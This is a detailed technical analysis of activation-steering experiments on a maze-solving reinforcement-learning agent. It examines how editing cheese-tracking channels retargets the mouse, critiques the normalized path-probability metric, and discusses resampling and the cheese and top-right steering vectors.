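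A reader commenting on the results published by Mini and colleagues asked for the success rates at those two corners. Turner guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right with around eleven edited activations, but said he hadn't calculated the rates. If he was right and the mouse arrived within the time limit, the forecast was too pessimistic about one corner and correct about the other.

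The demonstrations give stronger evidence on another question from the same list. TurnTrout asked whether at least some influences on the agent's decisions would be stored in an obviously interpretable way, such as a positive activation representing where the agent is trying to go. Most answers were between 50% and 90%. Because the question is only whether such influences exist, a few good examples are nearly enough to answer it. Channel 55 is easy to interpret, and editing it changes where the mouse goes. It is less clear whether the channel represents where the mouse is "trying to go" or only where the cheese appears to be. Reader B's answer depended on that distinction, at 99% if detecting the cheese in the early layers counted but only 15% if the question was about the inputs to the dense layers.

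Another question asked whether someone could change what the agent was trying to do without affecting its general ability to solve mazes, which is close to asking about a goal pointer. Most readers doubted it. A, B, C and E gave between 12% and 30%, while D gave 60% and F gave 80%. B, who gave 12%, made an exception for edits that only change where the network perceives the cheese, and raising an activation in channel 55 may be such an edit.

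## How often the edited agent followed the route to the new square

Mini and colleagues made one systematic measurement of retargeting, on the first 100 mazes the game generates. They took the cheese out of each maze and aimed an edit at every open square, including the ends of long side branches. For each target, they calculated how strongly the edited network favoured the correct moves along the route there. They didn't count how often the mouse reached the target, and their score can be high even when it rarely does.

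### How the score works

To score a target t steps away, the group took each square on the only direct route to it, ran the edited network with the mouse there, and read off the probability of the correct move. The score, which they call the normalized path probability, is the geometric mean of those t probabilities:

P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Here sᵢ is the square the mouse is on after i correct steps, aᵢ is the correct move from that square, and π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability the network gives to that move. The product is the probability that the mouse reaches the target without a wrong or wasted move. Taking the t-th root gives a typical probability per step. If the target is the start square, there are no probabilities to multiply, so the group used the probability of staying put.

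Without the root, squares would score lower simply because they were farther away. A mouse that makes the correct move 90% of the time has a 59% chance of walking a 5-step route directly but only a 1.5% chance on a 40-step route, and with the root it scores 0.9 on both. A mouse that chose equally among the five moves would score 0.2 for every target.

The score has three advantages. The group could calculate it exactly, without the noise of sampled runs. It doesn't count reaching the target by chance as success, which matters in small mazes, where even random moves often get there. And a mouse that merely tended to move towards the target would score lower wherever the route bent away from it.

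However, many of the steps in the score are easy. A 13×13 maze has 49 cells joined by 48 openings. Routes alternate between cells and openings, and each opening has only two neighbours, so on about half the steps of any route the mouse can only go forward or back. The same is true at many of the cells. The few steps where the mouse has to choose between branches have the same weight in the score as the easy ones.

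### Five conditions

The group calculated the score under five conditions and gave averages for two of them, taken over all open squares in 13×13 mazes:

| Condition | Change | Average score, 13×13 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | Not stated |
| Channel 55 | One activation at +5.5 | 0.647 |
| "Effective" channels | One activation in each of seven channels at +2.3 | Not stated |
| All eleven channels | One activation in each at +1.0 | 0.695 |
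| Real cheese | Cheese on the target square, network unedited | Not stated |

The eleven-channel edit did slightly better than the single-channel edit, and the seven-channel edit came in between. Mini and colleagues stress that editing more channels worked better even though the single-channel edit used a larger value in its one channel. Summed across channels, however, the single-channel edit was the smallest, at 5.5 compared with 16.1 for seven channels and 11 for eleven. These totals can't fully explain the results, because the eleven-channel edit did better than the seven-channel edit with a smaller total.

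If the game's maze sizes are equally common, the two averages probably come from only about eight mazes. Those mazes provide nearly 800 targets, but targets in the same maze share long stretches of route, so their scores tend to be correlated. The comparison between edits is more reliable than either average because both edits were tested on the same mazes and targets.

Mini and colleagues removed the cheese to reduce variance, which is sensible, but it made the task easier than in the demonstrations, where the mouse often had to ignore real cheese to reach the target. Without cheese, the edit only had to overcome the mouse's habit of going to the top right. The averages therefore don't measure how well an edit works when there is cheese elsewhere in the maze.

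### How the group tuned the edits

The group tuned the +5.5 for channel 55 on seed 0, which is one of the 100 test mazes and appears to be 13×13. They also tuned the strength of the eleven-channel edit to improve retargeting, but did not say which mazes they used. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), a later paper that steers a small grid-world agent between two routes, is stricter and selects the strength of its edits using only validation data.

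The overlap probably didn't inflate the averages much. Each edit has only one strength to adjust, which leaves little room to fit particular mazes. If tuning raised seed 0's score by 0.1, the average over eight mazes would rise by only about 0.01.

A bigger gap is that neither these conditions nor the single-maze edits include a control on channels that don't track the cheese. *Editing the Goal* (2026), which edits a robot-control network to change what the robot reaches for, pairs each edit with a control, such as setting the same number of randomly chosen features to the same values. A similar control in the maze would show how much of the improvement depends on the choice of channels.

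### Real cheese works better

Placing real cheese on the target square gave higher scores than any edit. Mini and colleagues argue that if the network tracked cheese only through the eleven channels, editing them would probably work as well as moving the cheese. They conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they didn't find.

They are probably right, since the search by eye could easily have missed some channels. But the gap could also arise if the eleven channels carried all the information about the cheese's location and the edit imitated their activations poorly.

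The edit might differ from real cheese in at least two ways. It sets all eleven channels to the same value, while real cheese may produce a different value in each, and later layers may depend on those differences. The edit also marks a single cell, which is too coarse to pick out every square. Real cheese can affect several neighbouring cells by different amounts, which might give later layers a more exact location.

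An experimenter could separate these explanations by running the network with cheese on the target, copying the complete grids of the eleven channels, and inserting them into a run without cheese. If the scores still fell short of those for real cheese, the missing information must be in the other 117 channels. Mini and colleagues don't report path scores for this condition, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the cheese signal lies outside the eleven channels.

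### A high score with few arrivals

A score of 69.5% does not imply that the mouse reached 69.5% of the squares, or that it reached a typical square in 69.5% of runs. Readers could easily infer either, because Mini and colleagues sometimes describe a higher score as a higher "probability of successfully retargeting the policy". Two invented examples show why neither follows.

In the first case, the target is 20 steps away. The mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.99 on 19 of the steps, but at one fork it takes the correct branch with probability 0.01. The score is (0.99¹⁹ × 0.01)^(1/20), or about 0.79. That is well above the average for the eleven-channel edit, even though the mouse takes the wrong branch at the fork 99 times out of 100.

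The mouse might return to the fork and get another chance. If it settled in a dead end, as the unedited mouse does in seed 0, it would reach the target in about 1% of runs. If it tried the fork 24 times before the run ended, it would reach the target in only about a fifth of runs.

In the second example, the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.7 on every step and stands still the rest of the time. It never takes a wrong turn, so it always arrives if given a reasonable number of steps. On average, it needs about 29 steps to complete a 20-step route. Its score is 0.7, which is lower than the score of the mouse that almost always goes wrong.

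Undoing the root gives the chance of a direct run with no wasted moves, which is about 0.8% in the first example and 0.08% in the second. This doesn't fix the ranking, because both measures penalize standing still as much as taking the wrong branch, even though a pause only adds one step and a wrong branch can make the whole run fail.

The score in the first example also rises with the length of the route. With one fork at 0.01 and every other step at 0.99, the score is 0.39 for a 5-step route, 0.79 for 20 steps and 0.90 for 50. The mouse is equally likely to go wrong at the fork in all three cases, but the longer routes have more easy steps, which raise the score.

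This dilution matters most for side branches, because the route to one often begins along the top-right path. Suppose a target is three steps inside a branch that leaves the path after 17 steps. A mouse that ignored the edit and headed for the corner might give a probability of 0.95 to each of the first 17 correct moves and 0.05 to each of the last three. Its score would be 0.61, slightly below the 0.647 average for channel 55, even though it would almost never enter the branch.

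The 0.647 is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding average for the unedited agent, which Mini and colleagues show only as a heatmap of one maze. Their other plots show that edits raise the score on average at every distance from the top-right path, although scores fall with distance and in larger mazes. But we can't tell from the averages how much of the score the mouse would have earned by going to the corner as usual.

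High scores for squares on the path to the top-right corner are poor evidence that the edit redirected the mouse. The score covers only the route up to the target square, so a mouse that passes through the square on its way to the corner scores the same as one that goes there and stays.

### Why 0.695 can't be converted into a success rate

The score is a typical probability per step, but raising the average score of 0.695 to the power of the route length does not give the share of runs in which the mouse walks directly to the target. The average covers many squares with different scores, and averaging before taking the power gives a different answer from averaging afterwards. For a 20-step route, 0.695²⁰ is about 0.0007, or 0.07% of runs, which would be correct if every target were 20 steps away and had a score of exactly 0.695.

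Suppose again that every target is 20 steps away, but half have a score of 0.99 and half a score of 0.40. The average score is still 0.695. The mouse has an 82% chance of walking directly to a target in the first half and almost no chance for one in the second, so the average chance is about 41%. In the most extreme case, 69.5% of the targets would have a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, and the average chance would be 69.5%.

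The same average score could therefore occur with an average chance of a direct run anywhere from 0.07% to 69.5%. The real mazes complicate this further because their routes vary in length, and the scores probably vary with length.

Even the correct figure within that range wouldn't be an arrival rate, because a mouse can pause or backtrack and still arrive. A mouse that scored 0.695 on every target and stood still the rest of the time would reach all of them. The average therefore rules out very little about how often the edited mouse reaches the chosen target.

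### What the released code could compute

The paper doesn't report how often the edited agent reached the new square. The group counted full runs only for the unedited agent. For edited runs, there are only Turner's informal guesses about two corners.

Studies of other agents have counted complete runs. *Editing the Goal* reports how many episodes the robot completes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which edits an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, counts an edit as successful only if the agent then solves the level in the intended way.

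Turner's group could have produced the same kind of figure by counting full runs. The *procgen-tools* code they released can load the trained networks, edit their activations, move the cheese, and calculate the move probabilities at every open square. It also has tools for full runs. The group usually preferred arrow drawings to watching runs, which helps explain why they scored probabilities instead.

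The simplest approach is to run the edited agent many times for each target and count how often it arrives. With 100 runs per target, the standard error would be at most five percentage points for any one square, and much smaller for an average over many squares. *Mouse-in-the-maze experiments*, by johny-b, later built on the same tools and included a script that compares full runs of the original network with those of a modified one.

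The rate at which the mouse reaches the new square can also be calculated exactly, without sampling any runs. The game is deterministic, as Cobbe and colleagues note, and neither the network nor the edit depends on earlier moves, so the chance of each next square depends only on the mouse's current square. Its movement is therefore a Markov chain, from which arrival rates can be calculated. A reader of Mini and colleagues' first write-up, a March 2023 post, suggested analysing the same chain to find where the mouse spends its time in the long run, as a better summary of how much an edit changes behaviour.

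Let fₖ(s) be the chance that a mouse on square s reaches the target within k steps. At the target, fₖ is always 1. Everywhere else, f₀ is 0, and each further step follows from the last:

fₖ₊₁(s) = Σ π(a|s) × fₖ(s′)

The sum runs over the five moves, and s′ is the square that move a leads to, or s itself if the mouse stays put or hits a wall. After 500 rounds, the value at the start square is the chance of arriving within 500 steps.

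An arrival rate is useful only if it comes with a step limit. The network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited time the mouse would eventually reach every open square, with or without the edit. A limit tied to the length of the route would be stricter than a flat 500 steps.

The calculation takes little compute. For one target in a 13×13 maze, it needs the network's output at 97 squares, so covering all 97 targets takes 9,409 evaluations per condition. The path score already uses many of these outputs. It omits only those at squares off the route, which determine whether the mouse recovers from a wrong turn.

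Doing this for all five conditions would give figures that the averages can't. The difference between the edited and unedited rates would show how many arrivals the edit causes, and the rate for real cheese would show how many the mouse was capable of. The same chain also gives the average number of steps in a successful run. If successful runs were usually little longer than the route, the mouse would be following the corridors, whereas very long runs would suggest that it had wandered onto the target.

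## Where retargeting failed

The edits worked well for targets close to the top-right path and badly for targets far from it. Mini and colleagues found this strong regional pattern, which averages over whole mazes don't show, by plotting the path score against each target's distance from that path.

The distance is the number of steps along the corridors from the path to the target square. Because the mazes have no loops, every square off the path belongs to a side branch that joins the path at a single junction, so the distance measures how far into a side branch the target lies.

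Comparing results by the target's depth in a branch is the closest the published data come to testing whether the mouse will walk into a dead end because an experimenter marked a square there. But depth doesn't show how far the target is from the end of the branch. A square two steps in may be the end, while one twenty steps in may lie on a corridor that continues much further. Depth also doesn't show which way the branch runs, so the mouse may or may not have to walk away from a deep target before reaching it.

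### The score by depth

The group plotted this curve for the seven-channel edit, averaging the score over all targets at the same distance from the path. The average is about 0.9 for targets on the path. It is below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off the path and stays at about 0.2 out to 50 steps.

Random moves would also score 0.2, but the edited mouse is probably not moving at random. Suppose the target is 40 steps into a branch that leaves the path after 20 steps, and the mouse makes each correct move along the path with probability 0.9. For the whole route to score 0.2, the typical correct move inside the branch must have a probability of only about 0.09. Random movement would give it 0.2, so the edited mouse favors other moves there, presumably ones that lead out of the branch.

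The low scores also show that the edit fails at more than the junction. The score includes every square on the route, even those the mouse would rarely reach by itself. If the mouse missed the turn into the branch but walked straight to the target whenever it started inside, a long route would still score well. A 50-step route would score 0.75 if the mouse had a one-in-a-million chance of taking the correct turn and every other correct move had a probability of 0.99. The route would need about six such turns to score as low as 0.2. More likely, the mouse also turns round in plain corridors.

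Maze size may explain some of the fall, though. In a 3×3 maze no square is more than two steps off the path, and only large mazes have squares 40 or 50 steps off it. The far end of the curve is therefore based on fewer mazes, which makes it noisier, as Mini and colleagues note, and those mazes are all large. They didn't plot the curve for mazes of a single size, which would have separated the effect of distance from that of maze size.

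### Better at every distance, but still poor far out

The unedited mouse also scores worse on targets deep in side branches. To allow for this, Mini and colleagues divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The ratio reaches about 5 near the path, then falls with distance but stays above 1. They conclude that retargeting makes the mouse more likely to reach a square however far it is from the path.

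An edit can raise a target's score and still fail to bring the mouse there. For example, if an edit multiplies the score of a target 40 steps away by 1.5, from 0.13 to 0.2, the chance of walking there without a wrong or wasted move rises about eleven-million-fold but is still only about 1 in 10²⁸. The mouse could also arrive after some backtracking, but we can't tell from the higher score whether it usually does.

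The ratio could also fall with distance even if the edit's influence didn't. Suppose an edit raises the chance of the correct turn at one fork from 1% to 50% and changes nothing else. The ratio is then 2.2 for a 5-step route but 1.08 for a 50-step route, because the same change is averaged over more steps. This averaging can't explain why the score itself falls, because extra easy steps would raise it.

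The group's conclusion is also a little stronger than the plot supports, because an average above 1 can include targets that the edit made harder to reach. Their description suggests that they averaged the ratios of individual targets. If so, an edit that doubled one target's score and halved another's would have an average ratio of 1.25, even though it helped one target as much as it harmed the other.

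A few targets may also account for much of the peak. No score can exceed 1, so a score can rise fivefold only if it is 0.2 or less without the edit. Few targets near the path probably score that low, because most routes to them run largely along the path, where the unedited mouse tends to go anyway.

### The top left and the bottom right

Distance from the path doesn't show whether retargeting worked better in some regions of the maze than in others. In their first write-up, Mini and colleagues give their impression that the single-activation edit works reliably for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. The difference they saw between the top and bottom halves of seed 0 seemed to hold in other mazes too, though they hadn't measured it.

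The only figures for particular corners are Turner's off-the-cuff guesses of 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. Turner was answering a reader's question about the largest mazes, with the real cheese left in the top right.

Turner had watched many edited mazes, but his guesses are not measured results. He gave no time limit, and he described the edit as "locally" retargeting the mouse, which might mean something easier than sending it across a whole maze. The guesses also aren't comparable with the distance curve, because the group removed the cheese for that measurement. When the cheese is present, it adds to the mouse's tendency to go to the top right. Turner thought that also subtracting the cheese vector, which would weaken the attraction to the cheese, might raise the rates.

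The reader had also asked how often the unedited mouse finds real cheese in those two corners, but Turner didn't answer that part. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports that the mouse hardly ever reaches real cheese in the bottom-right corner of 25×25 mazes. If Turner's 14% applies to mazes of that size, the edit may bring the mouse to that corner at least as often as real cheese does. But his guess may equally have been too high, or he may have had smaller mazes in mind.

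The gap between the two guesses is odd, because depth in a side branch can't explain it. Flipping a maze across the diagonal from the start to the top-right corner swaps the top-left and bottom-right corners. The maze generator is equally likely to produce either orientation, so both corners should be equally far from the top-right path on average. The flip also leaves the region where cheese could appear in training unchanged, so the two corners were equivalent in training.

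If the gap is real, it must come from an asymmetry in this network, such as a stronger tendency to go up than to go right. Training can easily produce such an asymmetry even when the task is symmetrical. But Turner may have been generalizing from a few mazes like seed 0. The group scored every open square in 100 mazes, so they could have checked by averaging the scores in each quarter of the maze, but they published no such averages.

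Mini and colleagues also replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a maze with real cheese in the bottom-right corner. In most of the 36 mazes they show, three of each size, the mouse went to the top right anyway. This makes the evidence about the bottom right slightly better than a guess, but they didn't try the top left in this set, so the comparison between the two corners still rests on impressions.

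### Small mazes and large mazes

The group's statements about maze size seem to contradict each other. Turner wrote in a follow-up on a different edit that the mouse tends to be less retargetable in smaller mazes and that he didn't know why. But the average score over the 100 mazes fell under all three edits as the mazes got larger.

Both can be true because someone watching an edited mouse notices how much its behaviour changes, while the score measures how well the mouse follows the route to the target. The score also counts any part of the route that the mouse would have followed without the edit.

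In a small maze, most squares are on the mouse's usual route. A 3×3 maze has seven open squares, and five are always on the top-right path. The mouse can score well on those five whether or not the edit has any effect. A 25×25 maze has 337 open squares, and a top-right path that never doubled back would cover only 49. The rest lie in side branches, some very deep, and bring the average down.

As an invented example, suppose the edit raises the average score from 0.85 to 0.88 in small mazes and from 0.35 to 0.50 in large ones. The edited mouse then scores much better in small mazes, but the edit raises the score more in large ones. Calculating the real effect would require the unedited average for each maze size, which Mini and colleagues don't give.

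The edited layer is also coarse, which is another reason to expect little visible steering in small mazes. All nine squares of a 3×3 maze, including walls, share four cells. The score doesn't drop much when steering is hard to see, because a mouse that walks through one target on its way to another can score well on both.

Turner saw the same weakness with an edit that strengthens the mouse's attraction to the top-right corner. The edit usually had less effect in smaller mazes. For example, it had no effect in seed 1, a 3×3 maze, though this could be because the mouse was already going to the corner.

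### Was the training region too small?

An obvious possible explanation for this pattern is that the mouse, which was trained with cheese only near the top-right corner, never learned to respond to marks elsewhere in large mazes or to find its way to them.

If this is the cause, real cheese should also fail to attract the mouse in the regions where the edit fails. That is at least broadly true, since the unedited mouse often ignores cheese far from the corner. Where a branch ends should also matter more than its depth. Some branches leave the top-right path early, wind through the maze and end near the corner, where cheese did appear in training. Edits should work better for targets at the ends of those branches than for equally deep targets elsewhere.

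Results with real cheese suggest the same. The unedited mouse always found cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, and some of that cheese was presumably far down a side branch. But such cases are probably uncommon, because *Localizing goal misgeneralization* notes that the decision square tends to be closer to the cheese when the cheese is in the training region. Nobody has published the equivalent comparison for edited mice.

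Edits to the networks trained with larger cheese regions would be a more direct test of this explanation. If it is right, those edits should work farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues published no distance curve for these networks. Any improvement may be limited, because the n = 15 network still tends to neglect cheese far from the corner.

### Does the corner win at the forks?

Training may instead have left the mouse with an attraction to the corner that competes with the edit. At forks where the corner and the marked square lie in different directions, the mouse would head for the corner if the marked square is far away. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, but they differ on whether the mouse could reach the marked square if nothing else attracted it.

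The failures fit this account well. When the single-activation edit didn't work, the mouse usually continued to the top right, as it did after most of the bottom-right replacements. If the edits had simply disrupted its navigation, the mouse would have been more likely to wander or stop in odd places. The low scores deep in the branches also fit, provided that the corner draws the mouse back along corridors as well as at forks.

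There is also some causal evidence, though it comes from tests with real cheese rather than retargeting. *Localizing goal misgeneralization* reports that silencing one later channel that pushes the mouse upwards raised its success rate from 40% to 52% in 15×15 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. In some of those mazes, the upward push had therefore been stopping the mouse from reaching cheese it could otherwise reach. The mouse still failed in nearly half of the mazes, so competition from the corner may not be the whole explanation, or other channels may have kept pushing it upwards.

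Repeating the experiment with edited mice would help explain these failures. If silencing the upward push also improved the scores of marked squares deep in the bottom right, the mouse would have the ability to reach them, and the pull toward the corner would have been masking it. If the scores barely changed, it would be more likely that the mouse lacks that ability.

### More forks, or missing channels?

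Longer branches usually contain more forks, which give the mouse more chances to go wrong. A mouse that chose correctly at each fork with probability 0.8 would get through three forks without a mistake 51% of the time, but would get through ten only 11% of the time. If this explained the failures, being in the bottom right or the corner would not matter in itself, and a long corridor without forks would be as easy as a short one.

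Extra forks on longer routes would lower arrival rates, but they can't by themselves explain why the score falls with distance. The score is a typical probability per step, so a mouse that does equally well at every fork scores about the same on long and short routes, as long as forks are about as frequent on both. The measured score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so the mouse must be doing worse at individual steps. If longer routes also have more forks, arrival rates would fall even more steeply with distance than the score does.

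Channels other than these eleven may also track the cheese, as the higher scores for real cheese suggest. The edit would then give the network a weaker or contradictory signal, which might not overcome its tendency to head for the corner when the target is far away.

But missing channels would explain why the failures are far from the path only if those channels matter more there. They might, since channel 42 seems to have an effect only in certain parts of the maze, and any channels the group missed may be just as local. Plotting the score for real cheese against distance from the path would test this. If real cheese kept a high score 30 steps into a branch where the edit's score had collapsed, the likely cause would be missing channels or a poor imitation of the known ones. Mini and colleagues show results for real cheese only in a heatmap of one maze and in overall comparisons.

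Missing channels can't be the main cause everywhere, because real cheese activates every channel and the mouse still seldom reaches it in the bottom right of the largest mazes. For those targets, the problem must be in how the later layers use the signal. The training region and the attraction to the corner both explain this, but the published data slightly favour the attraction, because the mouse so often ends up at the corner and because suppressing the upward push helped.

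### Routes that lead away from the target

These breakdowns don't show whether the edited mouse can navigate the corridors to the marked square or only tends to move towards it. No published breakdown separates targets by whether the mouse must first move away from them to reach them.

A target's depth in a branch is a poor measure of whether the edit can steer the mouse round bends. One branch may run 20 steps almost straight to its end in the bottom right, and a mouse that only leaned towards the target would follow most of it. Another may be just six steps long but curl round a wall, and the same mouse would get stuck at the first bend. On the distance curve, the first target ranks as much harder than the second. Targets on the top-right path don't help either, because the mouse follows the many bends in that path without any edit.

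The informative steps are those where the correct move increases the mouse's straight-line distance from the target and the unedited mouse would have moved differently. A high probability of the correct move at those steps would be good evidence that the edited mouse follows the route. A low probability there, combined with high probabilities wherever the route runs towards the target, would suggest that it leans towards the target instead. The group had already calculated the probability of every correct move on every route to get their scores, so the comparison would need only the maze layouts and a regrouping of those probabilities.

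## Replacing and subtracting the cheese signal

Clamping activations in the cheese-tracking channels can change where the mouse goes, but this doesn't show what information those channels normally carry. Besides the cheese's location, they might encode nearby walls or how strongly the cheese should attract the mouse. The researchers investigated this by replacing the channels' activations with ones from other mazes, and by adding and subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the whole layer's activations.

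### Borrowing activations from another maze

Mini and colleagues hypothesized that the eleven channels' effect on the mouse's moves depends only on where the cheese is in the image. They tested this by resampling, a technique they took from causal scrubbing. Lawrence Chan and others proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to check claims about what a part of a network computes.

The experimenter runs the network on a second maze and saves the activations of the eleven channels. The experimenter then runs the network on the original maze with the mouse on each open square in turn, each time overwriting the eleven channels with the saved values and leaving the other 117 unchanged. The saved values come from a single run on the second maze, so they don't match the mouse's position or the walls in the original maze.

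If the hypothesis is right, none of that should matter as long as the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should behave as though the cheese had moved there.

Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% when the second maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The standard error of each figure is at most 3.5 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

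The hypothesis isn't strictly true, though, or the 11% would be zero. The group concludes that the channels also have a weak effect through something other than the cheese's location. Some of the 11% may be trivial, because a small disturbance can change the most probable move if two moves had nearly equal probabilities.

The figure could be as low as 40% even if these channels carry the cheese's location. The new location may be down the same branch as the old one, or the mouse may head for the corner in both cases. The other 117 channels also still come from the original maze, and some of them may mark the original cheese.

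### An average that hides the fork

The group also measured how much resampling changed the move probabilities in the first 30 mazes. They used total variation distance, the amount of probability that shifts from some moves to others, averaged over every open square. As a control, they resampled eleven channels picked at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Second maze has cheese in the same place | Second maze chosen at random |
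|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, the cheese's location matters for the cheese-tracking channels and not for the random ones. But the result was weaker than the group expected. Under their hypothesis, the 0.88% should be close to zero, but it is higher than either figure for the random channels.

They suspected that the channels they had picked had an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves, so any disturbance to them would have a larger effect. One comparison supports this. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with a random maze, while resampling channel 52, which they chose at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases. Control channels matched by influence would have tested this better than randomly chosen ones.

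The procedure may also have weakened the contrast. The paper lists drawing a new maze as a step to repeat for each channel. If the group did this, the eleven channels in the random condition could have marked cheese in eleven different places, which is not much like moving the cheese to a single new place. Some of those marks would have landed in the padding around a small maze, where the mouse can't go.

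A bigger problem is that the average covers every square. Suppose that in a 13×13 maze, which has 97 open squares, resampling shifts 80 percentage points of probability from the cheese branch to the corner branch at the decision square and changes nothing else. Most runs would then end somewhere different, but the average change would be only 0.8 points. A shift of 0.8 points at every square would give the same average and hardly affect where the mouse goes.

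A reader of Mini and colleagues' first write-up worried that small changes in unimportant squares could hide an important one in the average. In the group's pictures of seed 0, the average change was 0.2% with cheese in the same place, and the arrows looked the same as before. With cheese elsewhere, the average change was still only 1.3%, but the mouse ignored the real cheese and went towards the top right. The count at the decision square, 40% against 11%, is therefore better evidence than the averages.

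### Natural marks for distant cheese

Retargeting may fail far from the corner because the later layers mishandle the oversized value in a clamp. Resampling can help test this explanation because it avoids oversized values. The network itself produced the resampled activations in response to real cheese, with every channel at its usual strength.

But after the bottom-right replacements, the mouse still mostly went to the top right, so oversized values can't be the whole reason for the failures. The transplant isn't entirely natural either. The other 117 channels come from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, so any of them that track cheese would encode a different location from the eleven replaced ones.

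### The cheese vector

Before they found the eleven channels, the group had already weakened the mouse's cheese-seeking with a cruder edit to all 128 channels at once. It uses the cheese vector, which is the difference that cheese makes to the layer while the mouse is at its start:

v = A(m, c, start) − A(m, none, start)

Here A stands for all 32,768 activations, m for the layout of the walls and c for the square with the cheese. The group computed v once for each maze and then applied it wherever the mouse went:

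A′(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + α × v

The mouse's current square is s. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. Mini and colleagues tried to find better values of α, but the values they tried made no appreciable difference.

Over the first 100 mazes, subtracting the vector cut the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of that probability went to the move towards the corner, while standing still or turning back stayed about as likely as before. The move towards the cheese became noticeably more likely in only one maze, by 0.005. Adding the vector had almost no effect.

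Any large disturbance might stop the mouse from reaching the cheese, so as a control the group also tried adding random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries. The arrows became short and scattered, and the mouse no longer behaved fully coherently. When the group subtracted the vector instead, the mouse still travelled competently, but not to the cheese. The group shows the random control in only one maze.

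### Is the subtraction just hiding the cheese?

The group first thought the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese. If it did, adding the vector should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it didn't. Grietzer suggested instead that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one particular location. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another with cheese in the same location, even if the walls differ.

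The vector from seed 0 also made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls but cheese on the same square. A vector often transferred to another maze if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, and usually failed otherwise. That distance is roughly the width of one cell in the layer's grid.

In one of the reported failures, seed 0's vector did nothing in seed 3. This result is less informative than it looks, because seed 3 is only a 5×5 maze and the vector may have fallen on its padding.

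The arithmetic also comes close to guaranteeing that subtracting v hides the cheese from the network. When the mouse is at its start, the subtraction leaves exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. The group argued that the result is still not trivial, because this equality no longer holds once the mouse moves.

Each activation depends only on a limited window of the maze, so the identity can fail only for activations whose window contains both the cheese and either the mouse's starting square or its current square. If the cheese is more than a window's width (about 15 squares) from both of those squares, measured along the rows or the columns, subtracting the vector removes the cheese signal exactly. In smaller mazes the match is only approximate.

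The group's examples roughly fit this. Subtracting the vector gave the same arrows as removing the cheese in seed 12, a 23×23 maze, and in seed 0, a mid-sized one. The arrows differed in seed 7, a 5×5 maze. The group compared the two conditions only in pictures of a few mazes, so we don't know what the median probability of 0.03 would have been if the cheese had been removed.

One reader reasoned that subtracting the cheese from the pixels would just erase it from the image, and so expected the edit to work at every layer where the network is still decoding the image and to stop working where it starts to plan. Turner had tried the vector at all the available layers and kept the layer that looked interesting. He later recalled that the vector didn't really work at the others.

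This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, at least for earlier layers, where the windows are narrower and the subtraction should remove the cheese signal more exactly. Turner was speaking from memory, and the group published no comparison of layers.

The subtraction also works in networks other than the n = 5 one. Turner had predicted with 80% confidence that it would visibly work in at least 7 of the other 14 networks that Langosco's group had trained. It worked in all those that ever go out of their way for cheese, although the n = 2 network does so too rarely to give a clear result. In the n = 14 network, the edited mouse weakly avoided the cheese, and Turner thought a smaller coefficient might work better there.

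### A vector for the top-right corner

A teammate told Turner that if this kind of editing was as promising as he claimed, the maze agent should have more than one such vector. Turner had already looked for others and failed. He tried again, and his first idea worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

Building on Grietzer's observation about reachable squares near the top-right corner, Turner opened a corridor to that corner in a maze and ran the network on the original and opened versions, with the mouse at its start and the cheese in the same place. The top-right vector is the activations for the opened maze minus those for the original. The formula printed by Mini and colleagues reverses this subtraction, but their illustration agrees with Turner's account. The corner had to be reachable, as an isolated open square there didn't have the same effect.

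Adding this vector in seed 0 sent the mouse to the corner instead of its usual dead end on the right. Over 100 mazes, it raised the probability of moving towards the corner at the decision square. In seed 0, half the vector had a minor effect and the full vector a strong one. Multiplying the vector by five had little more effect than the full vector, and at ten times most moves were still sensible. At twenty times, the mouse tended to go down and left.

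Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, either in the individual examples Turner shows or across the 100 mazes. The mouse went to the corner as readily as before.

The top-right vector also transferred between mazes, though sometimes only partly. The vector from seed 0 took the mouse to the corner in seed 2, but in seed 28 the mouse went up and then right without quite reaching it. When Turner added the vector from seed 1 in the larger maze of seed 60, the mouse went to the middle of the maze.

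He called this strange. A plausible reason is that seed 1 is a 3×3 maze, so its "top right" is close to the middle of a larger maze. A vector that pushed the agent up and right in general would not have made it stop there. If this reading is correct, the vector encodes a specific location, much as the cheese vector does.

Turner then added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector on the same run. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The group was surprised that the vectors didn't interfere with each other.

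This is a fairly easy test to pass, however, because both edits favour the corner over the cheese and so conflict little. They may also hardly overlap. The cheese vector is zero where the cheese doesn't affect activations, and the top-right vector is zero far from the new corridor, so unless the cheese is near that corridor, each edit mostly changes activations that the other doesn't.

### A place or a strength of desire

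Subtracting the cheese vector weakens cheese-seeking, but adding it does not strengthen cheese-seeking, and a vector from one maze does not generally work in others. The last two results suggest that the vector does not measure how much the mouse wants cheese.

All three results make sense if the vector marks a place. Subtracting it erases the mark, and adding it strengthens a mark that the later layers have already picked up. When the vector comes from a maze with distant cheese, there is no mark for it to erase.

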